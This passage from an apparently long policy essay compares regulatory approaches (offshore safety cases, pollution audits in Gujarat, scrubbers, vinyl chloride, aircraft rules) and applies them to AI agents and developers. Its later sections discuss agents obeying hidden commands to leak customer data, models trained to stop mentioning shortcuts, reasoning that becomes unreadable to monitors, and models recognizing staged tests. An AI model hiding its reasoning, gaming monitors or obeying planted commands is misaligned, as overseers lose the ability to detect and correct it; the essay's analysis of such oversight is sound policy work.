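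### What regulators need in order to review the plans

In 2015 HSE carried out 135 planned inspections at 104 offshore installations. Teams of specialists typically stayed for two or three days. HSE's offshore division had about 125 people, including experts on wells, diving and emergencies, and reviewed about 100 safety cases a year. Operators paid for the time it spent on them.

The American offshore regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), works very differently. In 2016, its inspectors, numbering about 120, made more than 20,000 inspections, or roughly 170 each. Most visits lasted a few hours and consisted largely of testing equipment and checking for a list of possible violations. Inspectors with that experience may be good at finding a faulty valve but have little practice at judging whether a company has missed a hazard.

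The U.S. Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) began requiring management systems after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. Operators had to analyze hazards and manage changes, as chemical plants did, and could at first audit themselves. BSEE found that many seemed more interested in documenting their programs than in applying them, and that they tended to adopt standard programs instead of designing their own. It then required outside audits, but it lacked the ability to accredit the auditors and left that to an industry body.

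Importing the safety case would not have solved this. *Lessons from the North Sea* (Steinzor, 2011) examined whether the United States should adopt it, and critics have cited the article to argue that a safety case depends heavily on the surrounding regulatory culture. In Britain and Norway, regulators, companies and unions discuss problems together. American offshore workers have no union, and regulators and companies have a more adversarial relationship. British cooperation also has a drawback, because HSE does not publish safety cases, so outsiders cannot judge whether it accepted a weak one.

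Firms that do dangerous work may also fall outside the regulator's authority. Contractors do at least 80 percent of offshore work in American waters, but BSEE's authority focuses on the companies that hold the leases, according to the National Academies' *Incentives of the Offshore Oil and Gas Industry Regulatory Structure* (2023). A law that required a hazard plan only from the retailer would similarly fail to cover the developer.

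A government could not copy HSE's system for every business that uses an AI agent. At HSE's rate of about 100 cases a year, a regulator would take a century to review 10,000 such businesses once. A regulator that reviewed only the leading developers would still have to hire people able to challenge them. BSEE has struggled to recruit engineers because the industry it regulates pays much more, and an AI regulator would probably face the same problem. Charging developers for reviews, as HSE charges operators, would help fund higher salaries.

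### Thin evidence and near misses

The National Academies' *Summary Assessment* calls claims about the advantages and disadvantages of all four kinds of rule "too often anecdotal" and finds a lack of systematic research on which kinds work and under what conditions. It advises regulators to choose rules that suit the problem, the industry and their own ability to enforce them. Even a well-designed rule may not work if the regulator lacks the staff for it and cannot get them.

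It also found that governments usually combine different types of rules. Even Britain's offshore system has specific requirements for evacuation and well control, while the American system combines hundreds of detailed rules with a required management system and liability for spills. Bennear (2015), in *Offshore Oil and Gas Drilling*, finds that the United States, Britain and Norway are converging on such a mixture, largely in response to accidents. That does not prove the mixture is best, because governments often respond to disasters by adding rules without testing whether the old ones helped.

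Where disasters are too rare for their number to be a useful measure of safety, the National Academies recommend tracking near misses and other warning signs. Offshore, these include small gas leaks, fires and brief losses of control over a well. Norway's regulator weights each type of incident and combines them into one measure of the risk of a major accident. It estimated that this risk had fallen by about half in a decade. The result depends on the weights, but the regulator can examine it even in years without a disaster.

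The same method could reveal a problem with the retailer's agent long before customers' data leaked. In an invented example, the agent obeys a hidden command to send out customer data 20 times a year, and a separate filter on outgoing mail stops all but 1 in 200 attempts, so data leaks about once in ten years. If a new model obeys such commands 60 times a year, the retailer will see about five blocked attempts a month instead of one or two. Assuming the filter still works as well, the retailer could learn within a few months that leaks have become three times as likely.

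Near misses should be counted as a rate. Among American offshore operators, losses of well control per hour worked almost doubled between 2013 and 2021. The number reported fell from nine to four, but there was much less drilling in 2021. The retailer should similarly count blocked attempts per thousand emails, and check whether an increase means more attacks, a weaker model or better detection.

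Firms also have to be willing to report. BSEE's confidential system for sharing near misses took more than a decade to attract companies responsible for 90 percent of offshore production, because many feared that their reports would end up in court. Companies report safety equipment failures much more completely because the law requires it. But because the near-miss system is confidential, BSEE does not know which company reported a near miss and cannot follow up. Commercial aviation protects such reports from use in penalties or lawsuits, and the National Academies suggest studying whether the same protection would work offshore.

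This evidence counts against Weil's proposal to charge AI companies punitive damages for near misses, at least where the company reports the incident itself. A government could protect firms that report promptly and penalize only those that hide a near miss. It should also avoid setting a maximum number of near misses. The National Academies warn that near-miss counts may not track the risk of disaster closely enough to serve as an enforceable limit. The retailer could also meet such a limit by no longer recording what its filter blocked.

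## Compliance theater under each kind of rule

Compliance theater is activity that satisfies a requirement without reducing the risk it was meant to address. Firms can engage in it under every kind of rule. A retailer that stops recording blocked attacks may satisfy its regulator without protecting anybody. If a rule requires approval for every refund over $500, the retailer might give one employee 400 of these refunds an hour. That leaves nine seconds for each, so the employee clicks "approve" without reading, and the payment log still shows every required approval.

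### Theater, violation, honest failure and gaming

If the retailer let its agent pay large refunds without approval, that would be a violation, and it would be visible in the log. Forging the approvals would be fraud, like the false records kept by the butcher in South Wales. An employee who reads each request carefully may still believe a clever lie, in which case the control was real but failed. Gaming a measurement also differs from theater, which often involves no number. Gaming does improve the measured number, but the harm continues, as with Volkswagen's laboratory tests.

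These categories overlap, and theater does not require bad faith. The employee who clicks through refunds may believe that another department checks them. An inspector who visits once may struggle to tell theater from an honest but weak effort, because both produce good paperwork and poor protection. The firm's response to bad news helps distinguish them. If an internal review finds that the employee approved 30 fraudulent refunds last month, a retailer that cuts the workload was trying to make the control work, while one that files the review and changes nothing probably cared mainly about having the control on record.

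### Why organizations drift into it

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained in 1977 why organizations keep procedures that have little to do with their work. Governments, customers and investors expect a respectable organization to have certain departments and policies, and having them brings money and approval whether or not they help. When a procedure gets in the way of the work, the organization can keep it for outsiders to see and let employees carry on as before. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling. They added that such organizations tend to avoid close inspection, which would reveal the gap between procedure and practice, and rely on the assumption that everyone is acting in good faith.

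The retailer could easily end up there. If a large customer asks whether it has an AI safety policy, a manager might write one that the programmer who sets the agent's permissions never sees.

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, showed how the paperwork can then change the law itself. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination by employers but did not explain in detail how to comply. Employers responded with written policies, grievance procedures and equal-opportunity offices, which lawyers and personnel managers recommended as protection against lawsuits. Judges gradually began to treat these structures as evidence that an employer was fair, so employers in effect helped decide what the law required of them. In 2011 Edelman and colleagues published a study of more than a thousand federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999, and found that judges deferred to these structures more and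 more, often without asking whether they worked.

Some of the structures did have an effect. In a 2006 study of 708 American workplaces, Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly found that diversity training did little to increase the share of women and Black people in management. Making a particular person or committee responsible for the result worked better. A court deciding whether a retailer's AI policy is more than symbolic could start by asking who is responsible for it.

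### What theater looks like under each kind of rule

Any kind of rule can lead to compliance theater, though people often associate it with prescriptive rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that "overly prescriptive legislation" can turn into "safety theater", according to Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*. He has a stake in the matter because his company would have to follow such legislation, but that does not make the warning wrong. It is more useful to compare how easily an inspector could detect theater under each kind of rule.

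| Kind of rule | Theater at the retailer | How to expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive rule | An employee approves every large refund without reading it. | Check the time spent on each approval, and plant some refunds that are obviously wrong. |
| Performance standard | The retailer tests several samples and reports the best. | Have the inspector draw the sample. |
| Management-based rule | The hazard plan sits unread in a folder. | Ask the staff on duty to carry out part of it. |
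| General duty | The retailer publishes a promise to use AI responsibly. | Ask what the promise has changed, or wait for harm. |

Compliance theater is usually easier to detect under prescriptive rules than under outcome-based principles. A prescriptive rule specifies an action, so the inspector knows where to look and what genuine compliance would involve.

Selectively reported test results can be harder to spot because each result may be accurate. Suppose the retailer's agent gets 2 percent of refund decisions wrong, twice the legal limit, and a sample of 300 passes if it contains no more than three errors. The agent has about a 15 percent chance of passing once. If the retailer secretly draws several samples and submits the best, the chance rises to about 55 percent with five samples and 80 percent with ten. An inspector who sees only the submitted sample could recheck all 300 decisions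 and find that the reported result is accurate. Having someone independent of the retailer draw the sample removes the problem, at least for harms common enough to measure.

Exposing an unread plan takes more skill, because the inspector has to understand the business well enough to notice what the plan leaves out, or spend time watching people work. Vague assurances are the hardest to challenge before an accident, because nobody can disprove a statement like "we take safety seriously." Edelman's findings suggest that such assurances may also hold up in court if the judge accepts a policy and a complaints procedure as proof of reasonable care.

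### Walruses in the Gulf of Mexico

American law required BP to have a plan for responding to oil spills before it drilled in the Gulf. BP's regional plan, dated June 2009, ran to 582 pages, and its plan for the Deepwater Horizon site added another 52. After the rig exploded in April 2010, the Associated Press reviewed both plans. CBS News' *BP's Spill Contingency Plans Vastly Inadequate* reports that the regional plan named a professor who had died in 2005 as its wildlife expert. The plan also listed walruses, sea otters and seals among the animals to protect, although none live near the Gulf. Several phone numbers for specialists and rescue offices were wrong.

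The walrus error was harmless in itself, but it is evidence that nobody had read the plan closely, including the officials who approved it. The plan had more serious faults in its treatment of oil spills. *Did Anyone Actually Read BP's Oil Spill Response Plan?*, from PEER, a group that represents public employees, points out that the plan didn't explain how to deal with a deepwater blowout. PR Watch's *BP's Government-Approved, Fake Spill Response Plan* adds that BP predicted clean beaches even after a spill ten times worse than early estimates of the real one.

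BP had also stated that it could remove nearly 500,000 barrels of oil a day from the water. The well released roughly 60,000 a day at its peak, and the government estimated that skimming vessels recovered about 3 percent of the total. A realistic exercise at sea might have shown in advance that BP's claim was false. Tony Hayward, BP's chief executive during the spill, told the BBC later that year that the company's contingency plans had been inadequate and that it had improvised from day to day.

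At a congressional hearing in June 2010, lawmakers observed that four other large oil companies had plans almost identical to BP's, and that three of those plans also mentioned walruses. Meyer and Rowan would expect this when a document is mainly meant to satisfy outsiders, because a copied plan does that as well as an original one. Deployers of AI agents could also buy copied hazard plans. An inspector who compares plans from 50 retailers could quickly spot identical passages, though some copying is sensible where the firms use the same model and face the same hazards.

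### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City tried a more specific requirement. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools every year for race and gender bias. Employers must also publish the results and tell applicants about the tools.

The audit compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 40 of 100 men and 24 of 100 women, the rate for women is 0.6 of the rate for men. Local Law 144 does not set a minimum ratio, so an employer could publish that result, keep using the tool and still comply, although it might be breaking other laws against discrimination. Publication helps only if applicants, journalists or regulators act on it.

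For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18 and notices to applicants from only 13, or about 5 percent and 3 percent. An outsider who finds no audit on a company's website cannot tell whether the company broke the law or was lawfully exempt. Some employers presumably used no automated hiring tools. Others may have decided that the law did not cover theirs, since employers have wide discretion over that question. SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, notes that the city narrowed the law's scope late in the drafting.

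The city also had trouble identifying violations. In December 2025 New York State's comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the state's auditors examined 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city had found one. The department struggled most when an employer had disclosed nothing, according to the comptroller's statement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). The comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

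Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) puts the law's penalties at $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones. An employer that expected the city to miss most violations might well have expected an audit to cost more than the fines.

The New York figures are therefore better evidence of weak enforcement than of theater by employers, many of whom did not even make a show of complying. If anything, the city's own checks were closer to theater, since it reviewed companies but missed most of what a second reviewer found. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. For AI agents, the lesson about scope is probably the most useful. A law that exempts some agents should require the deployer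 to record why it thinks an exemption applies, so that an inspector can check the reasoning.

### Paying auditors differently in Gujarat

The accuracy of an audit depends heavily on how independent the auditor is from the company being audited. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where many polluting factories had to hire outside auditors to measure their emissions. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high emissions risked losing a customer.

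*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half kept the existing audit system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians then visited some of the plants to repeat the measurements. In the second year, the randomly assigned auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

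Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. They reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but repeat measurements found that 59 percent did. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. The same audit firms reported more honestly under the new system than under the old one, so lack of skill cannot explain most of the false readings.

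The plants also polluted less, with the largest reductions among the worst polluters. This evidence is unusually strong because the researchers chose by lottery which plants got the new system. It shows that better audits can change what firms do as well as what they report.

The experiment does not show which change mattered most, because random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements were introduced together. It also took place where measurement was easy, since two technicians who put a probe into the same chimney should get similar readings. A regulator would find it harder to identify a dishonest auditor of AI models, because experts might honestly disagree about whether a model can resist hidden commands. And the plants had reason to fear an accurate report, because Gujarat's regulator could shut them down.

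### Safety reports from AI developers

AI companies publish long reports on the dangers of their own models. Outside readers usually cannot repeat the tests behind these reports, so they cannot easily tell whether a report describes real safety work or mainly reassures people.

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates advanced AI models, has compared several of Anthropic's reports with evidence from inside the company. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied mainly on a staff survey, which covered only 16 people according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including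 its own tests. Someone who read only Anthropic's report could not have recognized that its conclusion was true but poorly supported.

The next report, in August, was 186 pages long and concerned a more sensitive number: how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at AI making the company's progress about twice as fast (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. METR also read a private version of the report, in which Anthropic was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97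 from one of the company's leading indicators.

Brinsa notes that METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated the acceleration by October at about two and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. But Anthropic's public wording put the company on the favorable side of its own threshold and left out the doubt the company had expressed in private. Like selectively reported test results, the statement was defensible in itself but misleading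 because of what it omitted.

Other parts of the August report are hard to explain as theater. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes Anthropic's disclosure that one of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse had a gap that the company missed for eleven months. A company that wanted only to look safe would probably have left this out. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, praises the company for revealing alarming facts that it could have kept to itself. Still, we can't infer much from one voluntary disclosure about what else a company omitted.

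METR's closer review in the fall also had limits. Its staff spent eleven weeks on it, interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times and took no payment from the company, though they used its models for free. But Anthropic could refuse requests and remove confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal", in its words.

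Anthropic broadly accepts METR's conclusions. In a December 4 letter to a British parliamentary committee, White (2026), who runs the company's business in Britain and Ireland, defends the redactions by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White concedes that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify, but declines to give the committee the full version. Anthropic had already stated in an amended securities filing on November 10 that it had met its acceleration threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

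The best evidence of genuine safety work at OpenAI is its decision in September to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release the following month. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Delaying a flagship product is expensive, and a company whose tests were only for show would have little reason to do it. But outsiders cannot see how far the model fell short, or whether OpenAI has released others with similar results.

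Within days, a dispute suggested the opposite. The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1 that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation into how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

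OpenAI and the three researchers disagree about why they were fired. Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that OpenAI said the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak recalls being told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and says that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its interests. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Wang was told that the reason was access to an executive's email. Wang says the company had granted that access for recruiting and then failed to remove it when asked.

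OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it has not published the details, so the public cannot judge who is right. Either way, employees who see a colleague lose a job without a clear explanation after working closely with an outside evaluator may decide to tell evaluators less.

### Making theater harder

Gujarat's system of payment could work for AI with some changes. Developers could pay a fee to a regulator, which would choose and pay the evaluator and have a second team repeat some of the tests. Random assignment would matter less than it did in Gujarat, because few organizations can evaluate the most advanced models. METR's experience suggests that independence depends on more than payment, since a company that pays nothing can still control what an evaluator sees and publishes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes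 settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed their entire review, though it removed nothing. A law could let a regulator read the full evidence in confidence, which would protect trade secrets without letting the company control what every outsider sees.

Unannounced checks may be more useful to deployers than a better audit report. An inspector could send the retailer 20 plainly false refund requests from ordinary-looking addresses. An employee who reads them and catches nine in ten would approve about two, while one who clicks through without reading would approve all 20. The test costs almost nothing and measures how well the employee's review works, whereas the log records only clicks.

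But checks need consequences to work. In a later experiment in Gujarat, published in 2018 by Duflo and the same colleagues, the regulator roughly doubled its inspections of randomly chosen plants, and pollution hardly fell. The regulator mainly penalized extreme polluters, and it was already finding many of them without the extra inspections. Similarly, if a retailer that approved all 20 false refunds received only a letter, it might reasonably ignore the next inspection.

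Employees usually know before any inspector that nobody reads the plan. A government could protect employees who give safety information to an evaluator it has approved, even when company policy forbids it. If the company later dismissed one of them, an outside body could examine the reasons in private. In a case like OpenAI's, this would let someone other than the two sides see the evidence. A developer could still fire someone who leaked secrets to a competitor.

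Finally, an inspector can ask for a demonstration. RAND's study of California and the Nimrod review both describe officials who accepted a document when they should have looked at the work. At the retailer, the inspector might ask whoever is on duty to stop the agent, and time how long it takes. If the employee has to search for the instructions, the plan needs improvement, even if it is well written. The inspector should change the exercise from year to year, or the retailer will learn to perform one exercise well and neglect everything else.

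## Effects on innovation in safety techniques

A control that works today may fail against next year's models, so it matters whether a rule encourages developers to look for better controls. Teaching a model to read photographs of damaged goods is product innovation, while finding a way to stop it from obeying commands hidden in those photographs is safety innovation. Banning the sale of image-reading agents until they resist hidden commands would delay the product, but it would also give every developer a strong reason to look for a defense.

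### The usual argument and three problems with it

The usual argument is that prescriptive rules keep safety techniques from improving, while outcome-based rules reward better methods. A retailer gains little from inventing a better check on large refunds if employees must still approve them, but it can adopt the new check immediately if it only has to limit wrong refunds.

A rule can even prevent firms from finding a problem. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, give the example of a ban on using race as a variable in AI systems. A model could still discriminate through zip codes, and a developer that could not use data on race would struggle to notice this. They object to fixed performance levels as well as prescriptive rules, and prefer management-based regulation for AI.

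A fixed target gives no reason to do better than the target, which is one problem with the usual argument. A 1 percent limit on wrong refunds rewards the retailer for cutting its error rate from 3 percent to 1 percent, but not for cutting it further to 0.1 percent. The retailer might even avoid further improvement if it expected the regulator to respond by tightening the limit for everyone.

Firms also benefit less from the freedom to choose a method when they don't know what the regulator will accept. Suppose a new check would save the retailer $30,000 a year, but there is a 20 percent chance that the regulator will reject it, at a cost of $200,000. The expected cost of rejection is $40,000, so over one year the retailer does better by copying whatever the regulator last accepted. Offshore operators and British financial firms both tended to adopt standard programs even when the rules let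 them design their own.

A strict rule can create a market for a technique that nobody would otherwise have paid for. Ashford, Ayers and Stone (1985), in *Using Regulation to Change the Market for Innovation*, consider strictness the most important influence on innovation. They accept that detailed specifications may discourage new methods, but note that such rules spread the best existing method quickly. That could be a worthwhile tradeoff where many deployers have no controls at all. They also think a little uncertainty about future rules helps, because a firm that knows exactly what the law will require tends to do the minimum, while a firm with no idea may do nothing.

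### Scrubbers before and after 1990

Coal-burning power plants release sulfur dioxide, which damages lungs and causes acid rain. A scrubber removes it by passing the exhaust through a material such as wet limestone. From the late 1970s, American law required most new coal plants to remove 90 percent of their sulfur dioxide, which in practice meant installing a scrubber. In 1990 Congress replaced that requirement with tradable permits. Starting in 1995, the dirtiest plants needed a permit for each ton they released and could sell unused permits.

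For a plant that would release 100,000 tons a year without a scrubber, raising removal from 90 to 95 percent would cut emissions from 10,000 tons to 5,000. The owner gained nothing from this improvement under the old rule, but with permits at $100 a ton, the owner could sell the 5,000 permits no longer needed for $500,000 a year.

*Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (Popp, 2001) used patents and data on 180 scrubbers to test whether inventors responded to this difference. There were more patents before 1990 than after, contrary to what economists had predicted. But the older patents made scrubbers cheaper to run without making them remove more pollution. Patents from the 1990s did both, and each year's new patents raised removal by about 1.6 percent. The result held when Popp allowed for the possibility that older inventions had taken many years to spread.

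The scrubber data fit this explanation. Of the scrubbers installed under the 90 percent rule, 44 percent were rated at exactly 90 percent and only 17 percent were rated higher. Most of the rest were at plants that burned cleaner coal and had to remove only 70 percent. Among scrubbers installed under the 1990 law, 73 percent removed at least 95 percent.

This history is better evidence about fixed targets than about markets beating prescriptive rules, although people sometimes cite it for the latter. The old rule set a measured result, even though usually only one device could achieve it. The National Academies also classify tradable permits as a performance standard, in which each firm's limit depends on the permits it holds. Popp therefore compared a target that did not reward plants for improving beyond 90 percent with a price that did.

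*Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* (Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, 2005) instead gives strict regulation most of the credit for innovation in scrubbers. Before 1970, inventors filed no more than four relevant American patents a year, although the government was already paying for research. After Congress called for national air quality standards in 1970, the number never fell below 76 a year. The number of American scrubber suppliers rose from one to sixteen during the 1970s. In a statistical test, regulation accounted for 39 percent of the year-to-year variation in patents, while public research spending accounted for 4 percent.

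Even the expectation of a rule seems to have encouraged invention. Patents peaked in 1988, when Congress was considering a bill that would have required cheap, moderately effective scrubbers at every power plant. The bill failed, and the permit system that followed ended hopes of a large market for such scrubbers, because many plants could comply by switching to low-sulfur coal, which had become much cheaper to transport. Permits sold for around $100 instead of the $250 to $350 that forecasters had expected.

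The two accounts are mostly compatible. Strict regulation probably explains why so many people worked on scrubbers, and the form of the reward helps explain what they tried to improve. The evidence for the effect of permits is weaker, because it comes from one change in one country, when coal prices were also changing. Taylor and colleagues note that utilities typically switched fuel at many plants and put very effective scrubbers on a few, so the better scrubbers of the 1990s partly reflect which ones utilities chose to buy. The 1990 law also gave extra permits to plants that installed equipment removing at least 90 percent of sulfur dioxide.

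Studies of other industries do not settle how much the strictness of rules affects innovation. Taylor and colleagues review two well-known statistical studies. One found no link between patents and spending on pollution control, while the other found that patents followed spending by about two years.

### The vinyl chloride limit

Vinyl chloride is a gas used to make PVC plastic. In January 1974, B.F. Goodrich reported that workers at its plant in Louisville, Kentucky, had died of a rare liver cancer. The legal limit on workers' exposure was then 500 parts per million (ppm). OSHA proposed in May to allow no detectable exposure, but its *Standard for Exposure to Vinyl Chloride*, published that October, set the limit at an average of 1 ppm over an eight-hour day.

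Manufacturers had insisted that they could not survive such a limit. The Cry Wolf Project's *OSHA Vinyl Chloride Standard* quotes one manufacturer calling any limit below 50 ppm "simply a requirement for liquidation of a major industry". A federal appeals court upheld the limit in 1975, ruling that OSHA could require improvements that companies had not yet developed.

The industry survived, and Goodrich developed a way to strip leftover gas from the plastic before later stages of production, which it licensed to competitors. Later estimates put the cost of compliance at about a quarter of what OSHA's consultants had forecast. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), a study for Congress, found that misjudging the potential of new technology was one of OSHA's main weaknesses in general.

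The limit was a performance standard, though OSHA added prescriptive requirements, such as using ventilation and other engineering controls before relying on respirators. The case is therefore better evidence for strict rules than for either prescriptive or outcome-based ones. OSHA's *Vinyl chloride* rule also rewards employers for beating the limit by letting them stop routine air monitoring and medical checks when exposure is below an "action level" of 0.5 ppm, half the limit. A regulator could similarly inspect the retailer less often if its error rate stayed below half the legal limit.

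But strict rules do not always produce the technology they demand. *The Unsung Hero in American Innovation* (Mouzoon and Lincoln, 2011) lists the vinyl chloride rule among five that industry mostly resisted. The chapter appears on the website of Public Citizen, an advocacy group that favors regulation, and we cannot tell from a handful of successes how often strict rules succeed. In 1990, for example, California required that 2 percent of the cars sold by large manufacturers in 1998 produce no emissions, then dropped that requirement because carmakers could not build suitable cars at a reasonable price. Vinyl chloride manufacturers had an easier task because they mainly had to stop a known gas from leaking.

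### New rules for small aircraft

The United States replaced its detailed design rules for small airplanes with performance standards. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve each new design, and manufacturers complained that the old rules made it slow and expensive to introduce safer equipment. Congress ordered a rewrite in 2013, and the new rules took effect in August 2017.

The rules on spins show the difference. When a wing loses lift, a plane can drop into a spin. The old rules generally required a single-engine plane to recover from a one-turn spin within one more turn, but many fatal spins begin too close to the ground for any recovery. The new rules instead require that the plane not tend to leave controlled flight by accident, and manufacturers can choose how to achieve that. To show that they comply, they can follow industry standards the FAA has accepted or propose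 their own method.

Reviewers have found little evidence of the effect so far. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2020 that the FAA had no measures for judging how the new rules had affected safety or innovation. It is too early to learn much from accident rates, because most small planes now flying were designed under the old rules.

The FAA's broad performance standards were harder to apply to electric air taxis, which take off vertically and then fly like airplanes. The agency still had to decide what this new type of aircraft must do. It first planned to approve air taxis under the new small-airplane rules, but decided in 2022 to treat them as a special class. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2023 that gaps in the regulations and disagreements within the FAA had slowed the agency's progress.

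The old rules also left room for invention, because a manufacturer could prove that something else worked as well. In 1998 the FAA approved the Cirrus SR20, even though its maker had not shown in the usual way that the plane could meet the spin requirement. The FAA accepted a wing designed to resist spins, together with a parachute large enough to lower the whole plane, as equally safe. More than 200 people have since survived emergencies in Cirrus planes under those parachutes.

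### If the law required developers to read a model's reasoning

A lawmaker might be tempted to require a promising safety technique in which a second model monitors the reasoning an agent writes out before it acts. If the retailer's agent writes that it will follow a customer's instruction to ignore the refund policy, the monitor can block the payment.

In July 2025, researchers from several leading developers and universities recommended more investment in monitoring models' chains of thought. Their paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), calls the approach promising but imperfect and possibly fragile, and recommends using it only alongside other safety methods. The evidence was still encouraging in March 2026, when OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that leading models had little ability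 to control what their reasoning revealed.

The outlook was worse by the end of the year. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent. Better basic training helps them solve problems without writing out the steps, and some later training can increase their control over what they write. In December the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported on its pre-release tests of models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) finds that many of the properties that allow agents to be monitored are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

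Suppose a law passed in mid-2025 had required developers to monitor agents' reasoning and nothing else. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that a monitor reading an agent's reasoning catches 90 percent of its harmful actions, and one that checks only its actions catches 60 percent. If their misses are unrelated, 4 percent of harmful actions get past both (0.1 × 0.4). A new model's reasoning then reveals less, and the reasoning monitor catches only 50 percent.

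| | Old model: harmful actions missed | New model: harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning monitor only, as the law requires | 10% | 50% |
| Both monitors | 4% | 20% |

A developer with only the required monitor would miss half of all harmful actions and still comply with the law. It would have no legal reason to pay for the other monitor or to look for warning signs in the model's internal activity. If inspectors judged developers by how rarely the monitor raised an alarm, developers might train models to stop mentioning misconduct. Google once accidentally trained a model to stop mentioning shortcuts in this way.

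A lawmaker who had learned of that danger might ban any training that rewards or penalizes a model's reasoning, but that could block a useful technique. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's eventual output. It does not use a monitor's verdict, so the model is not directly rewarded for fooling one. In tests on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, it improved monitoring in all three. The method is new, and reasoning that predicts an answer might still omit a motive, but a blanket ban would make the method illegal before anyone had found out how well it works on the most advanced models.

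Leaving every technique to the developer can also lead developers to abandon useful safety techniques. Suppose a developer could make its model faster by having it reason in a compressed form that people cannot read. The developer would get the extra sales, while much of the harm from the model's undetected misconduct would fall on other people. A competitor that kept its model's reasoning readable might lose customers. Once all the leading models reasoned in unreadable form, regulators could not quickly restore readable reasoning, because developers would have to retrain or replace the models. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) argues that AI should not become more capable in ways that reduce people's ability to scrutinize it.

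A better law would protect the ability to catch misconduct rather than one method of catching it. It could require developers to stage several hundred harmful actions before releasing a model for sensitive work, and to report how many their monitors caught with and without access to the model's reasoning. Developers would have to reach a set detection rate but could use any combination of methods. They would also have to notify the regulator before any change likely to make the reasoning much less readable, and explain what would replace the lost information.

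Judging monitoring by its detection rate on staged actions would reward both a better monitor and a model that is easier to monitor. But the rate would be only as reliable as the staged actions, and a model might recognize them as a test. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers understand their limits poorly. A regulator should therefore be cautious about relying on any one number.

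### Keeping rules open to better techniques

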